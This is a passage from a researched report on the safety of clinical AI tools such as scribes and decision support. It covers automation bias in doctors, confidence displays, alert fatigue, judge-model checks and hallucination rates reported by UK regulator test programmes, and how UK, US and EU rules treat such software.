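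Doctors also vary widely in how often they correct AI-drafted notes. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, including 141 who used AI scribes. Of these, 41% said they corrected nearly all of their notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Without checking the notes, nobody can tell whether the second group has better software or reads less carefully.

### Wrong advice from a model

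Researchers can measure automation bias by giving doctors wrong advice and counting how many abandon a correct answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions on their own and then again after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

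The dermatologists in another experiment, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, were much harder to persuade.

| Experiment | Doctor wrong, advice right: doctor switched | Doctor right, advice wrong: doctor kept the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| *Psychological Factors* | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 487 of 569 (86%) |

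The more sceptical group followed bad advice less often, but it also ignored most of the good advice, so its overall accuracy improved very little. Counting only harmful switches would make that group look like the better users of AI.

Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and no source seemed to support it, physicians who had answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

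Relying on the citations was still sensible on average. The model was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But a grounding check that wrongly marks a claim as supported could do more harm than no check, because it removes a reason to doubt the claim.

### Experience, time and training

*Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

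| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The experiment overstates the danger from good software, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong and the researchers had first built up the radiologists' trust.

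*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of lung pathology software in which errors were rarer. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Adopting its error made the pathologist's reading worse in 12 cases, which is 0.2% of all assisted readings and one in ten of the wrong predictions. Clinicians get less practice at spotting errors when errors are rare, so the share they miss could rise as software improves.

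Time pressure seems to increase reliance on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, participants gave more weight to AI advice when they had to work quickly. When the advice appears may matter too. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely switched from a correct to an incorrect diagnosis, but wrong suggestions influenced them more when shown early. Asking for the doctor's own view first might therefore protect against automation bias, though it would use up some of the time the software saves.

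General teaching about AI has a poor record so far. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found studies in which knowledge of AI had no effect on decisions or made them worse. Penda's coaching changed clinicians' behaviour, but it trained them to act on warnings, not to catch the model's mistakes. If coaching makes clinicians follow red warnings more often, they will probably also follow more of the 4% that contain unsafe or inappropriate advice.

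### Showing clinicians a model's doubt

A confidence score could help if it made clinicians more careful with doubtful answers and more willing to accept sound ones. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians, all trained in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

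Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most encouraging result for displayed confidence, and it came from physicians who already had AI training. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so either could have caused the gain. The ratings also came from other models, which are less likely to repeat ChatGPT's mistakes than ChatGPT would be if it rated its own answers. Errors would be rarer in a clinic, so a smaller share of the warnings would be right.

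Other experiments had mixed results. The scoping review found only two studies that showed clinicians an AI system's certainty. In one, diagnostic performance improved overall but fell when the system displayed high certainty, perhaps because clinicians stopped checking. A high score on a wrong answer can therefore be more dangerous than no score, which makes the overconfidence of many language models a practical problem.

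Low scores don't always stop clinicians from agreeing with a model either. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's classification and its uncertainty score. When the classification was wrong, they still agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. The study didn't test the experts without scores, so the scores may have prevented some errors.

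Showing a system's uncertainty can also make people reject correct output. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* describes a randomised trial in which pharmacists checked whether a mock prescription contained the right medicine. Pharmacists who saw the software's uncertainty were more likely than those who worked alone or saw only its advice to reject a correctly filled prescription, even when the software suggested accepting it. Rejecting a correct diagnosis of sepsis could do much more harm than an unnecessary second check of a pill bottle.

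An AI system can explain its answer instead of giving a score, and the format of the explanation affects clinicians' accuracy. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments with a language model's help. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Reasoning gives a radiologist specific steps to check against the scan. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) describes, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

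Clinicians may also defer more to software when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is an argument for tools such as Abridge's Linked Evidence, which puts the relevant part of the transcript next to the note. The result from Chanda and colleagues is a reason for caution, because a source that only appears to support a claim can also persuade people.

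There is little evidence on reading time. Flags did not lengthen reviews in the CARE study, and the median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups. These tools apparently did not slow clinicians down much, but they did not save reading time either.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many, especially if many are wrong or trivial. COMPOSER's developers tried to avoid it by suppressing alerts for unfamiliar patients. Penda had to deal with it while writing the prompt for AI Consult.

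In early tests, the software raised so many red warnings about missing details in patients' histories that Penda adopted a more lenient standard. The details were often reasonable to ask about, but recording them all would have required a drastic change in how clinicians worked. The software also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. In another early version, acknowledging a red warning triggered a new check of whatever the clinician was still typing, which could produce another red warning.

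Even the improved version interrupted clinicians often. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour. If 35% to 45% of visits begin with a red warning, an officer would see roughly two warnings an hour. Njeri finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong. Correct but unhelpful advice can still add to clinicians' burden, and a false alarm rate doesn't measure that.

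A yellow warning led to one of Njeri's most important diagnoses. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but the software suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She could have ignored the warning without opening it. Requiring clinicians to open every yellow warning would keep them from missing cases like this, but it would also interrupt them for many minor problems.

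### The risk in unflagged text

Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear. The tick was meant to confirm that the check had run. But Njeri describes the tool as giving a "second thumbs-up or thumbs-down", so at least some users read green as approval. The physicians' ratings in the 2025 study show how reliable that approval was.

| Part of the visit | Error rate when left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
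|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Red visits had treatment errors twice as often as green ones, but the raters still found an error in a third of green treatments. For tests, the colours were almost uninformative. The raters' judgments were an imperfect standard, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

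If flags make clinicians read everything else less carefully, a check could increase the number of errors that get through. Whether it does depends on three rates: the share of errors the software flags (s), the share of flagged errors the clinician corrects (a), and the share of unflagged errors she still finds herself (u). The total share corrected is

s × a + (1 − s) × u

Suppose a doctor working without flags catches a third of the errors, as in the experiment with patients' messages. A new check flags 25% of errors, about what the pipeline for omissions achieved, and she corrects four in five of these, or 20% of all errors. To match her earlier performance, she has to catch at least 18% of the unflagged errors. If false reassurance lowers her catch rate for unflagged errors from 33% to 10%, she will correct only 27.5% of all errors, fewer than she would without the check.

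If the check flagged 60% of errors and she again corrected four in five of those, she would correct 48% of all errors from the flags alone, which is better than before even if she skipped the rest of the note. The danger is therefore greatest with a check that misses most errors but looks authoritative. The calculation assumes that the flagged errors are no easier for a doctor to spot than the others. If the software mainly flags errors that she would have noticed anyway, the check needs higher sensitivity to be worthwhile.

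None of the flagging experiments described here measured how carefully clinicians read the unflagged parts. A developer could measure this by planting errors that the software is known to miss, then comparing how often clinicians catch them with the flags on and off.

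## What regulators require of self-checks, and what a British test programme found

A hospital that buys one of these systems needs to know how many errors its checks catch and how often they raise false alarms. Abridge and TORTUS have not published false alarm rates for their checks, but a regulator could require them to. In the UK, that regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which oversees medical devices as well as medicines. It has been working out what to ask for through the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test products with the regulator before the rules are settled.

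Four companies completed the pilot, which ended in spring 2025, and a second phase with seven products ended a year later. A third phase, which focuses on monitoring products after release, opened in October 2026, according to the programme's web page, MHRA's *AI Airlock*.

None of the programme's findings is formal policy. The programme reports make recommendations, the workshop reports summarise what participants said, and the companies wrote the second phase's case studies themselves. The binding law in Great Britain is still the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, with stronger monitoring rules that took effect in 2025.

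### Whether a scribe is a medical device

In the UK, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Makers of Class I devices, the lowest risk class, certify their own products. An independent organisation called an Approved Body has to assess devices in Class IIa and above.

Ambient scribes are hard to classify because they write documents that doctors later use to make decisions. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* says only that some transcribing and summary tools may count as medical devices. In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), TORTUS describes its scribe as a self-certified Class I device and says that most scribes have this status. No outside body therefore checks how the makers of self-certified scribes monitor errors.

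TORTUS's scribe has since moved up a class, and on 24 June 2026 it became the first to be certified in Class IIa, according to the company's *first AVT certified UKCA Class IIa* (2026). X-on, a commercial partner, says in *TORTUS achieves UKCA Class IIa certification* that the certified uses include notes, referral letters and clinical coding but not diagnosis, and that a clinician must review everything before it enters the record.

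The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) warns makers not to rely on disclaimers to stay in a lower risk class. Regardless of its label, software that writes "appears to have iron deficiency anaemia" comes closer to a diagnosis than software that reports a result such as "low haemoglobin". The report recommends that makers use example outputs to show what a product does.

### Philips: a judge model for radiology summaries

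Philips is developing software that writes the "impression", the short summary at the end of a radiology report. To test such software on a wider range of cases, the company used a language model to generate 4,000 synthetic reports. A judge model then scored the impressions from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and groundedness (whether the report's findings supported them).

Two radiologists reviewed 70 of the judge's assessments and recorded whether they agreed with each score. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) gives these results:

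| Quality scored | Radiologists' verdicts that agreed with the judge |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 117 of 140 (84%) |
| Groundedness | 109 of 140 (78%) |
| Accuracy | 105 of 140 (75%) |
| Completeness | 91 of 140 (65%) |

The judge often counted an omission as a failure of groundedness, while the radiologists counted omissions only against completeness. As a result, a developer who sees a low groundedness score from the judge might look for an invented finding to delete when the real problem is a missing one.

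The judge also gave higher scores to impressions that contained recommendations, even inappropriate ones. Some impressions recommended surgery, which the radiologists considered outside their role. The judge tended to give high scores such as 9, so, as with VeriFact, some of the agreement may only mean that most of the text was good.

Philips ran a better test by planting errors in 20 real and 20 synthetic reports. It made five altered versions of each, for example by swapping left and right or reversing a finding. But MHRA doesn't report how many of these 200 versions the judge caught, so the project provides no estimate of the judge's sensitivity or false alarm rate.

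The MHRA's main concern was that a judge model may repeat the errors of the model it checks, which would make the check circular. The pilot report recommends more research before regulators accept evidence from judge models. The radiologists were not a reliable standard either. When two of them rated 20 pairs of real and synthetic reports, their scores showed no significant positive correlation.

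### AutoMedica: false and varying answers

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions about treatment. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a set of trusted documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. The documents were national guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and part of the British National Formulary, the standard UK guide to medicines. If the software finds nothing relevant, it declines to answer.

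Doctors asked either SmartGuideline or GPT-4o questions without knowing which they were using, and reviewers checked every answer. The company tested an early version and then an improved one.

| Version and system | Answers with a hallucination | Questions wrongly left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Early, SmartGuideline | 0 of 413 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Early, GPT-4o | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Improved, SmartGuideline | 0 of 436 | 5 (1.1%) |
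| Improved, GPT-4o | 23 of 436 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

None of the 436 answers contained a hallucination. That is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%, or about one answer in 146. This is the 95% upper limit, calculated in the same way as the limit on cancers among cleared mammograms.

The comparison also favours SmartGuideline because a system built on NICE guidelines will match them more often than a general model. Only seven of GPT-4o's hallucinations were factual errors. Twelve were correct statements that did not match the source material, and eight involved the wrong guideline (some answers had more than one fault).

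The unanswered questions, which the pilot report calls "omissions", were unnecessary abstentions. Some depended on how the question was worded. SmartGuideline could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". The project rated these failures as low risk because a missing answer can't mislead a doctor. An answer that recommends a drug but leaves out a contraindication would be much more dangerous, and the tests did not count omissions of that kind.

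AutoMedica also asked 1,000 questions ten times each to see how much the answers varied. On two measures of similarity in meaning, the repeated answers scored 94% and 97%. These scores are encouraging, but two answers can be very similar in meaning overall and still give different doses. MHRA also reports a semantic entropy of 7. On the usual scale, the maximum for ten answers is 2.30 nats, so this figure must measure something else, perhaps variation in wording.

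### Recommendations for notes and summaries

In February 2025 MHRA held a workshop on hallucinations for clinicians, regulators and AI specialists. Some participants proposed sorting uses of language models into three zones, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*. Administrative support would be a safe zone. Note-taking and summaries would be "Caution Zones", where software could draft under close human supervision. The highest-risk uses would be off limits without human oversight.

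Participants also suggested that makers agree an acceptable hallucination rate before approval and keep measuring the actual rate after release. They wanted systems to be able to reply "insufficient information", and makers to publish their systems' hallucination and omission rates. Some argued that an omission can be as harmful as a false statement, particularly when the clinician doesn't know anything is missing.

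The Phase 2 report recommends treating human review as a safeguard that can weaken over time, because people who rarely find errors may stop looking closely. Makers who rely on review to control risk should therefore monitor whether it still works. The report suggests tracking signals such as how long clinicians spend on each draft and how much they change.

Both signals are ambiguous, since a doctor may make fewer edits because the drafts have improved.

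In the pilot, the company Newton's Tree did such monitoring by tracking how often staff at two hospitals agreed with AI readings of chest X-rays. Agreement rose over time in Glasgow but stayed about the same in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were all trainees, and some of their sessions were at night, while three of the four Leeds readers had more than ten years' experience. The rise may be a sign of automation bias, but the analysis was interim, and with four readers at each site, one person could have caused the increase.

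### TORTUS: notes that could influence a decision

In the second phase, TORTUS measured how often its notes contained unsupported text that might affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. It used a judge model, GPT-5.2, to identify which unsupported passages could have such an effect. One flagged passage recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, although nobody had given that advice.

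With no safeguards on, 39% of notes from real consultations contained at least one such passage. TORTUS's correction system, the Shell, reduced this to 17%. A second safeguard blocks typed instructions that ask the scribe to do something outside its purpose, such as write a treatment plan. With both safeguards on, 20% of notes contained at least one such passage.

The second safeguard had worked well on mock consultations because TORTUS had added a typed prompt to each one, and some of those prompts were requests of this kind. Real users seldom made such requests, so the safeguard had no significant effect for them. The MHRA uses this example to argue that makers should design tests around how people will use a product.

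The 39% probably overstates the danger. In the mock consultations without safeguards, an average of 2.1% of each note was unsupported, and the judge flagged 2.2% as able to influence a decision, so it must have flagged almost every unsupported passage. Clinicians in TORTUS's earlier study rated only 44% of unsupported sentences as major.

### NHS England: checking a summary after each update

NHS England's Safe Summarisation drafts summaries of hospital stays. One model extracts word-for-word quotes from the notes, the software confirms that they appear there, and a model writes each section from the quotes. A further check lists points for the clinician to verify, and the clinician accepts, edits or rewrites each section.

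To measure quality, NHS England uses questions that clinicians wrote in advance about what a good summary should contain. A language model answers each question twice, once from the notes and once from the summary, and the software compares the two answers:

| Similarity of the two answers | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | Strong match |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Partial match, flagged |
| Below 0.4 | Likely omission or hallucination, sent to a person |

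If the notes answer a question but the summary doesn't, the score is zero. Like Fox and colleagues' pipeline, this method can therefore detect omissions, but it will miss any important fact that the clinicians' questions don't cover.

NHS England wanted to use such measures in a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates in advance, along with the tests they must pass. The maker can then make these updates without a full reassessment each time, but an update that fails its tests cannot go ahead. In one test, the team replaced the underlying model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4.6 and compared the results.

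This would be a good use of automated checks, but it may not apply to the products that need it. Draft UK regulations published in 2026 allow such plans only for devices that an Approved Body oversees, but NHS England intends to self-certify Safe Summarisation as a Class I device. A discharge summary tool that NHS England introduced at two London hospital trusts is also Class I, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*. The MHRA also says that a judge model is not sufficient as the only safeguard for a product like this.

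### The United States and the European Union

US law puts more weight on whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

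Mammogram software does not meet the first condition. A guideline assistant that shows the passages behind its advice could meet all four, but a confidence score alone would not meet the last one, because "90% sure" gives a doctor no reasons to review. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The four conditions still apply because they are in the statute, which guidance can't change.

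Software that qualifies for the exemption needs no FDA review of its accuracy. In effect, the law lets software show doctors the basis for its recommendations instead of providing evidence about its errors. That is a weak substitute if doctors are easily persuaded by sources that only seem to support a wrong answer, as Chanda and colleagues' results suggest. The exemption doesn't settle the status of an AI scribe that makes no recommendations, though separate exclusions for administrative and record-keeping software may cover it.

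The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. A self-certified Class I product would not be high-risk on that ground. Makers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. They must also design the system so the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and override it.

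The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028, so makers should check the latest consolidated text for the current date.

| | Accuracy or confidence information | Display of sources or reasons | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, device regulations | No specific rule for AI | No specific rule | No specific rule, but NHS England's guidance expects users to review every scribe output |
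| US, exemption for decision support | Not among the four conditions | The clinician must be able to review the basis | The clinician must not rely mainly on the software |
| EU, high-risk AI | Accuracy must be in the instructions | Users must be able to interpret the output | The design must allow effective oversight |

None of these rules sets a required level of calibration, a minimum share of errors that a check must detect or a maximum false alarm rate. They also don't require a system to display a confidence score with each answer. TORTUS notes that UK makers of AI scribes have no standard for reporting even hallucination rates.

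### Should regulators set fixed thresholds?

A fixed threshold commits a company to a standard before it sees its results. It also makes deterioration easier to act on, because everyone has agreed in advance when to stop an update or start an investigation. Without a threshold, a company can describe almost any error rate as acceptable, and a hospital has little basis for objecting.

Choosing an acceptable error rate is difficult. Some experts in the second phase wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians said they couldn't guarantee that for their own work. The MHRA also reports support for combining the frequency of errors with their severity, because under a single rate an invented holiday counts as much as an invented allergy.

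A result can meet a threshold and still hide a problem. One example discussed in the second phase was cancer-detection software whose sensitivity was about 91%, above its 90% target, but varied noticeably from week to week. Software for skin lesions could also do well overall but badly on darker skin. Conversely, in a large enough sample, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to affect any patient.

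Limiting one kind of error can also increase another, as happened when the early version of SmartGuideline left questions unanswered. An AI scribe could meet a strict limit on unsupported claims by deleting every doubtful sentence, including true ones.

The strongest objection to a national threshold is that error rates depend on who or what does the checking, as Fox and colleagues showed with their strict and lenient reviews. A rule that scribes must make errors in fewer than 5% of notes would mean little unless it also specified the notes, the reviewers and the definition of an error.

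For such a test to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one note in 1,000 contains a major error, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 notes and find no major errors.

Thresholds are easier to justify for comparing a product with its own earlier versions, using the same test cases and checker each time. Regulators could start with these comparisons and require companies to publish sensitivity and false alarm rates together, measured on naturally occurring errors that clinicians have confirmed. They could set a national minimum once different companies' figures measure the same thing.
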